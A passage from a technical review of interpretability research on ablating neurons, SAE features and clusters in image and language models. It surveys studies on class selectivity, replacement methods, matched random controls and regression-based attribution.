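Researchers had long drawn attention to units that are active mainly for one class or kind of object. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network needs such units more than others. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They then set one neuron or channel at a time to zero and measured how much the error on test images rose.

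Removing more selective units did not generally do more damage. On MNIST the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and removing many highly selective neurons had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so less selective channels tended to be more important. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which is also high for units that carry information about several classes.

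The index may explain part of this, because the division removes all information about the size of the activations. A channel with a mean activation of 0.02 on trucks and zero elsewhere has a perfect index of 1, but deleting it will usually change very little. A channel with a mean of 5 on trucks and 3 elsewhere has an index of 0.25.

A memorisation experiment in the same paper matters for any class label. Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of some or all of the training images. When every label is shuffled, "truck" refers to an arbitrary set of images, which the network can only memorise. They then removed increasing numbers of units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on true labels. The same difference appeared when they added random noise to all the units at once.

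Networks trained on correctly labelled data showed a similar pattern. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The researchers' explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so random ablation is more likely to remove something the network uses.

All four labelling rules pick the class with the highest score, so they would assign classes to clusters even in a network that had memorised shuffled labels. Ablation would also reduce training accuracy more in that network than in one that had learned general patterns. A class label and a large fall in training accuracy after ablation therefore don't rule out pure memorisation.

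Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. In a network with 365 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. The researchers ablated single channels in two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes or on the 365 scene classes in the Places dataset, and recorded the change in accuracy for each class on held-out images.

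Removing an AlexNet channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1 point.

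The largest of 365 drops is partly luck, because some class will do worse by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random and removed the resulting directions instead of the original channels. The largest drops were smaller than with the channels, so the channels are more specialised than arbitrary directions.

Each paper was right about the quantity it measured. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective channels reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

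To test whether selectivity identifies the right class, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from a channel's selectivity for each of the 365 scenes, which scene would lose the most accuracy when they removed the channel. They trained it on channels from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on channels from two other copies. The classifier was right 38.1% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

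So selectivity tells us a lot about the effect of removing a channel, but for about three channels in five the classifier's prediction was not the class most affected. Some of those errors must be near misses. For the bed channel, "bedroom" would count as wrong because the removal affected youth hostels more. Using the correlation between a channel's activation and each class's predicted probability gave almost the same accuracy, 38.3%.

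Zhou and colleagues also removed groups of channels. For each class, they searched step by step for the channels whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five of these lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels made a negligible difference. The drops would probably be smaller on new images, because the search picked channels by the drops it measured. The experiment is good evidence that small groups of channels can be critical to one class. But it found those groups by ablation, so it doesn't show that any of the four labelling rules would find them.

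A network's training affects how useful a class label for a single channel can be. Applying dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer greatly reduced the largest class drop for every channel in that layer, because information about each class had spread over many channels. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had a similar but milder effect. In such networks, a group of channels is a more promising candidate for a class label than a single channel.

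Ablating units in a trained network can't show whether the network would have learned just as well without selective units. Leavitt and Morcos studied this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises the average selectivity of the units, with a coefficient that sets its strength. Penalising selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2% in ResNet18 and 1% in ResNet50, both trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting test accuracy.

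These networks recognise classes well with units that are hardly selective, so good performance does not require selectivity in single units. Combinations of units may carry the class information instead. Suppose one unit adds 1 to the truck and ship scores, and another adds 1 to the truck and cat scores. Neither singles out trucks, but when both are active, the truck score rises by 2 and the ship and cat scores rise by 1 each. The result is therefore stronger evidence against labelling units one at a time than against labelling clusters. It also does not show how a network trained without the penalty uses its selective units. Timing seems to matter too, since suppressing class-selective neurons late in training has little effect on final accuracy, but their presence early on is critical to successful training.

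Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, studied groups of units rather than single units. They split each layer's units into four equal parts by class selectivity, then split each part into four by average activity over all images, which gave 16 groups of the same size. They defined selectivity as a difference in mean activation instead of a ratio. They then ablated one group at a time in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet.

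They measured damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. In every network, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage on average. Few other groups mattered in AlexNet and VGG16, but in MobileNetV2, active groups with lower selectivity mattered as well. The effect varied widely by class. Removing the top group from one AlexNet layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, but no removal pushed "junco", a small bird, down by more than 60.

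The researchers compared this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the class from a group's activations. Probes did well on groups that were selective for the class, and also on groups that were much more active for everything else, since a probe can infer "junco" from the inactivity of a "not a junco" unit. Ablating the second kind of group had no effect on recognition of the class. Hayne and colleagues conclude that the units a probe singles out only partly overlap with the units a network uses.

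Since all 16 groups have the same size and come from the same layer, each serves as a control for the others. Two weaknesses remain. The damage score covers only images of the class under test, so it doesn't show whether other classes were affected equally. For AlexNet, the researchers sorted the units using 2,500 validation images from 50 classes, which is every validation image ImageNet has for those classes, so none were left to check the groups on new inputs from that set.

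The work of Hayne and colleagues is a reason to combine selectivity with activation size when labelling clusters. A contribution score already does something close to this, because it multiplies a feature's activation by its effect on the class.

### Labelling SAE features by class mean

*SALVE* (Flovik, December 2025) applies the mean-activation rule to SAE features, then tests the labels by editing the network. Flovik fine-tuned the convolutional ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on ten ImageNet classes, including church, golf ball and petrol pump. The SAE's input is the last layer before the class scores. Its encoder has no nonlinear function $\sigma$, so a feature's activation can be negative. Flovik therefore ranks features for a class by the absolute value of their mean activation on that class. Positive and negative activations of the same feature cancel out in this mean.

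In both networks, a single feature tended to dominate each class. To suppress such a feature, Flovik reduces the weights that run from the last layer to the class scores:

$$w'_{cj}=w_{cj}\,\max(0,\,1-\alpha|d_j|).$$

Here $w_{cj}$ is the weight from coordinate $j$ of the layer to class $c$, $d_j$ is how strongly the feature writes to that coordinate, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the church feature reduced test accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely changed accuracy on the other classes. The same procedure worked for the other classes and in the transformer.

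This edit weakens the same weights on every image, whether or not the feature is active, and also reduces the influence of any other feature that writes to those coordinates, so it is not quite an ablation. Flovik also tried steering, which shifts the activations by a fixed amount along the feature's direction, and got a similar result.

Flovik also adapted ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, to suppress the class using activations from one sample image and no SAE features. This too reduced accuracy on the class to nearly zero with little effect on the others. The network has mostly separated the classes by the last layer, so it is easy to delete one there without disrupting the rest. Such a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the labelled feature in particular.

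A feature shared between two classes is a better test of the labelling rule. One feature was often active on both churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left accuracy on churches largely unchanged, and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Based on the images that activate it, the feature could be labelled both "church" and "petrol pump", but the network depended on it only for petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that the network has other cues for churches, such as steeples and stained glass.

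Dominant features became rarer with more classes. Flovik trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and found one feature that was strongly active for babies, boys and girls. Another was active mainly for aquarium fish, and suppressing it lowered accuracy on that class. However, strong edits disturbed the other classes more than they had with fewer classes.

### The critical suppression threshold

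*SALVE* also measures how much each image depends on its class's dominant feature. Let $x_j$ be the value of coordinate $j$ in the last layer. Leaving out the constant term, the class score after an edit of strength $\alpha$ is

$$s'_c(\alpha)=\sum_j w_{cj}\,\max(0,\,1-\alpha|d_j|)\,x_j.$$

The critical suppression threshold, $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest $\alpha$ at which this score reaches zero. As long as $\alpha|d_j|$ stays below 1 for every coordinate, the maximum never comes into play and the score falls in a straight line:

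$$s'_c(\alpha)=s_c-\alpha R_c,\qquad R_c=\sum_j|d_j|\,w_{cj}\,x_j.$$

Setting it to zero gives $\alpha_{\text{crit}}\approx s_c/R_c$. When this threshold is low, much of the score comes through coordinates the feature writes to strongly, so a weak edit can remove the score.

The approximation can be far off. Suppose two coordinates contribute 6 and 2 to the church score, and the feature writes to them with strengths 0.8 and 0.1. Then $s_c$ is 8, $R_c$ is 5, and the formula gives a threshold of 1.6. But the first coordinate's contribution reaches zero at $\alpha=1.25$ and cannot fall further, while the second reaches zero only at $\alpha=10$, so the true threshold is 10. Flovik therefore also solves the full equation numerically. The approximation held for most images in ResNet-18 but failed for most in the transformer.

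The threshold is the point where no evidence for the class remains, but the prediction changes as soon as the margin falls below zero. In ResNet-18, the numerical thresholds were close to the edit strength at which accuracy on the class fell to 50%. In the transformer, predictions changed well before the thresholds.

Because every image has its own threshold, the measure could help separate a class-wide effect from one that depends on a few images. But Flovik's calculation leaves out images whose class score never reaches zero at any strength tried, which are the ones that depend least on the feature. The median of the remaining images' thresholds can make a class look more dependent than it is, so a class-wide claim would also need the number of images left out.

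The thresholds depend on the network's training as well as the feature. Ten SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different sets of features but gave nearly identical suppression curves. Changing how Flovik fine-tuned the classifier had a larger effect. With batches of 8 to 16 images, edits could reduce every class to nearly zero accuracy, but with batches of 64 to 128, even strong edits failed to do this for some classes.

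### Labels from the weights alone

All the rules so far need images or text to produce a label. Liu and Deng label SAE features in language models without any. A language model's output classes are its possible next tokens, and a matrix $W_{\text{U}}$ turns the final activations into a score for each one. Multiplying a feature's decoder row by that matrix gives the tokens the feature promotes:

$$\ell_{\text{U}}^{\,i}=\text{FinalNorm}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\big)\,W_{\text{U}},$$

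where FinalNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. For one feature in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the top tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "cold". A matching calculation pairs the feature's encoder column with $W_{\text{E}}$, the matrix of input token vectors, and gives the tokens that would activate it:

$$\ell_{\text{E}}^{\,i}=W_{\text{enc}}^{(\cdot,i)}\,W_{\text{E}}^{\top}.$$

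The first list describes what the feature does, and the second describes what activates it. In an image classifier, the counterpart of the first list is $d_i\cdot w_c$, the fixed part of the direct contribution.

Many features get no sensible label this way. Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were spelled alike and had similar vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. On the output side, 24% to 26% of features per layer passed on average in two Gemma 2 models, and 21% passed in Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages depend on the chosen cutoffs. About half of Gemma's features passed with the loosest cutoffs tried, and about a tenth passed with the strictest. Almost no features in Llama's early layers had a coherent output label, but more than half did in its last layer.

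To test the output labels, the researchers removed 100 labelled features in each of eight layers in two models. They compared each with a feature from the same layer that failed all three criteria, had a decoder row within 5% of the same length, and was active at the same position in the same prompt. For each test, they used the prompt on which the labelled feature was most active and measured the change in the score of that feature's top token.

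Removing the labelled feature changed the score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched feature. The labelled feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Some gap is unsurprising, because the researchers measured the token that the labelled feature points towards and the matched one does not. More interestingly, the effect persists through the later layers. Layer 5 of the larger Gemma model comes before most of the network, and the medians there were 1.36 for the labelled feature and 0.04 for the matched one.

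The researchers matched the features' decoder rows but not their activations, although the intervention subtracts the product of the two. The labelled feature was at its peak, while the matched feature only had to be active. If their activations were 40 and 2, removing the labelled feature would subtract a vector twenty times as long, even with decoder rows of equal length. This difference in activation may explain part of the gap in the results.

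A label from the weights can show which outputs a feature pushes towards when it is active, but not how often or on which inputs it is active. The removal test supports the link to outputs for strongly active features. As Liu and Deng point out, the test doesn't cover labels from the encoder side, because setting a feature to zero removes its output but doesn't show what activated it. A separate language model rated most of the token lists coherent, but it was given only the tokens, and a coherent list need not match the inputs that activate the feature in real text.

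A feature can also matter without promoting any recognisable token. Language models use attention to move information between positions in a text, and some features act mainly by changing where the next layer's attention goes. Liu and Deng removed features that their weight analysis had flagged as directing attention in this way. In the typical pair, removing the flagged feature changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature. Such a feature might be essential to an answer and still have no class label under this method.

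Clusters pose an additional difficulty because the weights fix what each feature pushes towards but not how active the features are relative to one another. In the wheel and steel example, suppose the gradients are fixed weights. Adding them up gives 1.3 for truck and 1.0 for ship, so the weights alone produce the label "truck". That label is right only for images on which the steel feature is less than 1.75 times as active as the wheel feature. It is wrong for the quay photograph, where the steel feature is six times as active.

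## How a cluster is removed and what it is compared with

Labeling a cluster with a class implies that the network will get worse at that class without the cluster. Testing this requires replacing the value of each feature in the cluster, because the later layers still need a number from every feature. The choice of replacement values can change the result.

### Ways to ablate

Let $h_C(x)$ be the activations of cluster $C$ on input $x$, and let $x_1,\dots,x_K$ be a reference set of other inputs. For SAE features, $h(x)$ is the whole layer's activations, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its decoder row.

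| Method | Operation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $h_C(x)\leftarrow 0$ | What can the network do if these features output nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $h_C(x)\leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_k h_C(x_k)$ | How much does the network use the differences in the cluster's activity between inputs? |
| Resampling | $h_C(x)\leftarrow h_C(x_k)$, with $k$ drawn at random | What happens if the cluster carries information about a different input? |
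| SAE subtraction | $h(x)\leftarrow h(x)-\sum_{i\in C}z_i(x)\,d_i$ | What can the network do without these directions if the rest of the layer stays the same? |

*Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 paper on language models, explains the difference between zero ablation and mean ablation by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average: zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. This is why ablating the cluster that pushes every image towards "truck" by the same amount has an effect under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

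The effect of mean ablation depends heavily on the reference set. Suppose a cluster adds 4 to the truck score on every truck and nothing on other images. If the reference set contains only trucks, the cluster's average contribution is 4, and ablation changes nothing on trucks. If it contains ten equally common classes, including trucks, the average is 0.4, and ablation lowers every truck's score by 3.6. The reference set for a class-wide claim therefore has to include the other classes.

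SAE subtraction needs one precaution. Feeding the network the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ without the cluster would mix the effect of the removal with the SAE's own error. Adding the error back solves this:

$$\Big(\hat h-\sum_{i\in C}z_i d_i\Big)+(h-\hat h)=h-\sum_{i\in C}z_i d_i.$$

Any replacement can do harm in two ways. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call them deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the network was using. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, as when resampling puts a cat's activations into a truck photograph. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that does the least harm on average:

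$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),M(x))\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the normal output, $M_a(x)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Any extra harm under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing, since the constant $a^*$ carries no information about the input either.

The test used GPT-2-small, a language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So most of the harm measured by the usual methods was spoofing. Optimal ablation has the same problem with the reference set as mean ablation, because a constant fitted on trucks alone can be the value that signals "truck".

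### Comparisons of the methods

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) removed randomly chosen attention neurons from three language models and an image classifier, ViT. Besides the usual methods, they tried "peak ablation", which sets each neuron to its most common value. The table gives accuracy in per cent after they removed half of the neurons.

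| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1 | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampling, best variant | 29.9 | 27.0 | 39.3 | 24.8 |

Most attention neurons have activations centred near zero, so the three constants used as replacements (zero, mean and peak) are often nearly the same number. Resampling did much more damage than the constants, but its replacement values came from inputs such as random pixels or random characters, which are more unusual than another ordinary photograph. With 90% of the neurons removed, accuracy was below 13% under every method. In ViT, the choice of neurons mattered more than the choice of constant.

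Newer comparisons also find little difference between replacing the activations of a selected set of components with zeros and replacing them with their means. Li and Subramani (2026) ablated the circuits for six tasks in five language models and measured the fall in accuracy in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. The falls under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they found the circuit. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school maths problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation.

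These results don't contradict those of Li and Janson, who measured changes in the model's output probabilities. Two replacement methods can differ greatly in how much they disrupt the model and still give similar accuracy, so a cluster test should compare margins under at least two of them.

### Switching one cluster off, or all the others

Switching the cluster off tests whether it is necessary, and switching off all the others tests whether it is sufficient. Together the two tests have four possible outcomes for a class:

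| Cluster off, others on | Cluster on, others off | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Class fails | Class survives | Necessary and sufficient: the network recognises the class through this cluster. |
| Class fails | Class fails | Necessary only: the cluster supplies something essential but works with other clusters. |
| Class survives | Class survives | Sufficient only: the cluster can do the job, but so can another part of the network. |
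| Class survives | Class fails | Neither: the cluster is irrelevant, or the class depends on many small contributions. |

A cluster that detects edges could be necessary for recognizing trucks without being sufficient, and it would be just as necessary for recognizing cats. Necessity alone is therefore not evidence that a cluster encodes the truck class.

Removing clusters one at a time can miss redundant ones. Suppose a network has one cluster for truck wheels and another for cargo beds, and can recognise trucks from either. Removing either cluster alone changes no answers, but removing both makes the network fail on trucks.

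In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in a small network trained on handwritten digits. They removed the 20 units in its first hidden layer one at a time and then in pairs. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the sixes after losing either unit, but misclassified them after losing both.

Joint removal also finds backup parts in language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks attention heads in GPT-2-small by the effect of removing them when other heads are also removed. The score is the chance that a true backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four replacement methods, joint removal scored between 0.941 and 0.974 and single removal between 0.603 and 0.753, so changing the method did not make up for removing only one head at a time.

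The test for sufficiency is more sensitive to the choice of replacement values than the test for necessity, because it replaces far more of the network. With twelve clusters, it ablates eleven at once. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ran both tests in a language model, on sets of components selected for particular predictions. Removing the selected components gave results that agreed to within seven percentage points, whether the replacements were zeros, means or resampled values. Keeping only those components preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampling. Even 33% is too low to call the components sufficient, but a cluster with a more borderline result could pass with zeros and fail with means.

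A cluster can also pass a sufficiency test for the wrong reason. If the only cluster left on pushes every image towards "truck", the network labels everything a truck and gets 100% of trucks right. The test therefore also has to measure how many cats and ships the network mislabels as trucks.

### The table of clusters and classes

To find out whether a cluster serves one class in particular, researchers can ablate each cluster in turn and record the change in accuracy for every class. This gives a table with one row per cluster and one column per class. The entry for cluster $k$ and class $c$ is

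$$T_{k,c}=\text{acc}_c-\text{acc}_c(\text{without cluster }k).$$

A positive entry is a fall in accuracy, and a negative entry is an improvement. In this invented example, the entries are percentage points:

| | Truck | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 62 | 5 | 1 |
| Cluster 2 | 40 | 44 | 38 |
| Cluster 3 | 2 | −4 | 55 |

Each row shows which classes a cluster affects. Removing cluster 1 lowers accuracy on trucks by 62 points and on the other two classes by an average of 3, so its specificity for trucks is 59 points. Removing cluster 2 also lowers accuracy on trucks considerably, but it lowers accuracy on the other two classes about as much. Cluster 2 probably contains general features that the network needs for all three classes.

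Reading down a column shows which clusters a class depends on. Trucks lose 62 points without cluster 1 and an average of 21 without one of the other clusters, a gap of 41. This comparison accounts for classes that lose many points whichever cluster is removed. If trucks lost 60 points each time, every cluster would look specific to trucks when read across its row, but the gap in the truck column would be close to zero.

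Li and Subramani used the column comparison, with tasks in place of classes and circuits in place of clusters. For circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by an average of only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. When they found the circuits with a second method, this gap was 5.4 points. For circuits made of single neurons, the corresponding gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. In the one model where they also tried SAE features, the features were about as specific as the neurons.

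The circuits made of larger parts were necessary for most of the tasks, meaning that removing them did more harm than removing random parts, but they were not specific to a single task. An experimenter who tested only one task would have had a clear result but could not have known that the other five tasks used the same parts.

### Early results class by class

The rows of such a table can vary widely, as they do for the digit network that Meyes and colleagues studied in 2019, which had an accuracy of 94.6%. Removing one hidden unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, but by less than 10 on four other digits. Removing another unit lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because the network stopped recognising 1s. Four of the 20 units had little effect when removed.

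Some removals improved accuracy on a digit. Removing one of the units lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on 5s by 5.7 points. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had given up accuracy on a few 5s to get many other digits right. The removal may also have lowered the scores of digits that compete with 5, in which case the network would answer "5" more often, both rightly and wrongly. We can't tell these explanations apart from the accuracy on one class, so a second table should report false positives.

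They also did an early form of cluster ablation in VGG-19, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. They took each filter in turn and removed it along with the filters in its layer whose weights were most similar to its own, up to a quarter of the layer. Accuracy fell for most classes and rose for a few. Removing filters from two of the layers lowered accuracy much more than removing them from the others.

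In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) tested how removing random units affects each class. They trained a small convolutional network on each of three sets of images: handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and items of clothing. They then removed a random half of the units in one layer, repeated this 100 times and averaged the change for each class. Some classes lost far more than others. In one ablation of the network for Japanese characters, the worst-affected class lost 30.9 points and the least affected lost 0.4.

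Classes with higher original error may lose more accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.6 for the Japanese characters, 0.48 for clothing and 0.26 for digits, but with only ten classes none of these is statistically significant. Whatever the cause, random removal can lower accuracy by 30 points on one class and not at all on another, so this pattern is not by itself a sign of a specialised cluster.

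### Matched random controls

Li and Subramani turn the comparison with random controls into a score:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed})-\text{acc}(C\text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing removed})}.$$

Suppose the network recognises 95% of trucks. Removing cluster 1 lowers this to 33%, and removing random sets of the same size lowers it to 83% on average. The score is (83 − 33)/95, or 0.53. If the random sets had also lowered accuracy to 33%, the score would have been zero, even though removing the cluster lowered accuracy by 62 points. Classes differ in how much accuracy they lose when random sets are removed, so each class needs its own score.

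The random features should come from the same layer as the cluster, since some layers are much more sensitive than others, as in VGG-19. They should also be about as active as the cluster's features. A random draw from an SAE would be almost entirely inactive features, and subtracting those changes nothing, so almost any cluster of active features would look important by comparison.

The features in a cluster resemble one another, unlike those in even a well-matched random set. Removing a cluster may therefore eliminate a cue and all its backups, while removing a random set weakens many cues slightly, so the other clusters in the table are useful controls as well.

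One random set is not enough, because random sets vary in how much harm they do. A cluster no different from 20 random sets has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of doing more harm than all of them. With twelve clusters and ten classes there are 120 comparisons, and about six would pass by luck. Researchers therefore need many more random sets, or a way of pooling the comparisons, such as the Fisher statistic that Hod and colleagues use.

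### Nine features in a language model

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this kind on the language model Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. One of their tasks, Word Content, assigns an arbitrary label to each pair of trigger words. For example, a prompt might establish that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find". The model then gets a list of words that includes "smell" and "produce" among distractors, and should answer "find".

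The researchers built 50,000 examples from 1,000 families of prompts, each with its own labels. They used only examples that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy before ablation was 100%. They selected features by activity alone. A feature had to be active at the last position of the prompt on at least 90% of all examples, and on at least 90% of the examples in at least 90% of the families. In one SAE with about 65,000 features, nine features met these conditions.

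Subtracting all nine features at the last position, while leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place, reduced accuracy to 18.4%. As a control, the researchers removed 20 random sets of nine other features with similar frequency and strength of activation, and accuracy averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Removing the original nine changed more than four in five answers from right to wrong, so the effect can't be confined to a few examples.

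The matching is limited because the selection rule had already taken every feature that met the activity conditions, so every control feature must have failed at least one of them. The controls were probably somewhat less active or less evenly active across families. This could account for part of the 75-point gap, but hardly all of it.

The paper also reports a p-value of about 5 in 10 million for the random sets. This appears to come from a test of whether random removal lowers accuracy below 100%, which it does, rather than a test of the selected set against the random ones. That comparison doesn't need a formal test here, because accuracy after removing the selected set is 18.4%, almost 19 standard deviations below the average for the random sets.

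Hoang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four tasks and three types of SAE. Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more than removing the random sets in all twelve combinations, but the size of the effect varied widely. On Word Content, accuracy was 76.5% after removing 25 selected features of another type of SAE and 93.4% after removing random ones. On a copying task, the corresponding figures for the same type of SAE were 95.7% and 98.3%. The result for a cluster can depend on the SAE that supplied its features, even for the same model and task.

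The nine features seem to support looking something up in the prompt. They do not encode an output class, because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. Four of them were also among the five features selected for the copying task, so the nine are not specific to Word Content. The researchers note that the test doesn't show that each of the nine is necessary.

### COAR: estimating effects from many random ablations

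Removing clusters one at a time says little about what happens when several are missing. COAR, short for component attribution via regression, takes the opposite approach. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, remove many random sets of components and use the results to estimate what each component contributes. For an image classifier, the procedure has three steps:

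1. Choose a random 5% or 10% of the network's components, such as convolutional filters, and set their weights to zero.
2. Record the margin on each image, and repeat with new random sets, 100,000 times for a large network.
3. For each image $x$, fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components were present.

If $S$ is the set of removed components, the fitted model is

$$m_{-S}(x)\approx b(x)+\sum_{i\notin S}w_i(x).$$

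The weight $w_i(x)$ estimates how much the margin on image $x$ falls when component $i$ is missing, averaged over many states of the rest of the network. The estimated effect of removing a whole cluster is the sum of its members' weights. Because each image has its own weights, researchers can check whether a cluster's estimated effect is similar across all truck images or large on only a few.

To test the estimates, the researchers removed new random sets and compared the predicted margins with the real ones. In ResNet-50, which has 22,720 filters, the average correlation was 0.65 when they removed 5% of the filters. Adding up the effects of removing each filter alone gave a correlation of 0.34. When they removed 10%, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.10. The advantage was smaller in a vision transformer, where the correlations were 0.76 and 0.65.

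COAR detects redundancy but underestimates it. Suppose the margin on a truck image is 4 if at least one of two filters is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing either filter alone has no effect, so the one-at-a-time method gives both a score of zero. If COAR removes 5% of the filters each time, the other filter is missing about 5% of the time, so each filter gets a weight of about 0.2. COAR then predicts that removing both filters lowers the margin by 0.4, when it actually falls by 4. This error is likely to be large for a cluster of similar filters, so good predictions for random sets don't guarantee good predictions for clusters.

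Shah and colleagues also used the weights to find filters that matter to one class. They scored each filter by the difference between its average weight on the class and its average weight on other images, divided by the standard error of that difference. This ranks filters with a consistent effect across the class above those with a huge effect on a few images. Removing the eight highest-scoring filters for "chain-link fence" lowered accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy unchanged. On a separate set of sketches, the same removal lowered accuracy on fences from 54.9% to 27.5%, while the average over all classes stayed at 24.5%.

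If researchers treat whole clusters as the components, they may not need a regression. Twelve clusters can be on or off in only 4,096 combinations, few enough to run every one. The results would include each cluster removed alone, each kept alone, and every pair removed together, which could reveal redundancy between the two.

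## What removing clusters has shown about classes

Published tests have given conflicting results on whether clusters encode classes. Some clusters matter a great deal to a network, but no more for one class than for another, while other groups of features affect one class or concept and little else. Much of the conflict comes from how researchers chose the features and what they compared them with.

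### Clusters formed without class labels

In 2021, Hod and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether clusters formed without class labels matter more than random groups of neurons, and whether these clusters matter more to some classes than to others.

They trained five copies each of small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, and five of a VGG network with 13 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. They also used VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18 networks already trained on ImageNet. They applied spectral clustering with two measures of similarity, connection weights and squared rank correlations between activations. With each measure, they clustered both the whole network at once and one layer at a time, which gave four sets of clusters per network.

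Clusters from the whole network can span several layers, so the researchers cut each cluster into single-layer pieces and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. To ablate a group, they set all the weights into and out of its neurons to zero. They then measured the fall in overall accuracy on test images, and the range of the falls across classes:

$$\text{range}(C)=\max_c T_{C,c}-\min_c T_{C,c},$$

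where $T_{C,c}$ is the fall in accuracy on class $c$ without cluster $C$. If accuracy falls by 62 points on trucks, 5 on cars and 1 on cats, the range is 61. If it falls by 40, 44 and 38, the range is only 6, although the cluster does more damage overall.

To summarise a whole network, they ranked each cluster among its 19 random groups. The rank becomes a percentile $p$, which is 0.025 if the cluster had the largest value of the 20, 0.075 if it came second, and 0.975 if it came last. The Fisher statistic averages the negative logarithms of these percentiles over the network's $n$ clusters:

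$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

If clusters were no different from random groups, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and $F$ would average 0.98. A first place contributes 3.69 and a last place only 0.03, so a minority of top-ranked clusters can raise $F$ even when most others rank low. Under the null hypothesis, $2nF$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, which the researchers used to compute p-values. They then corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

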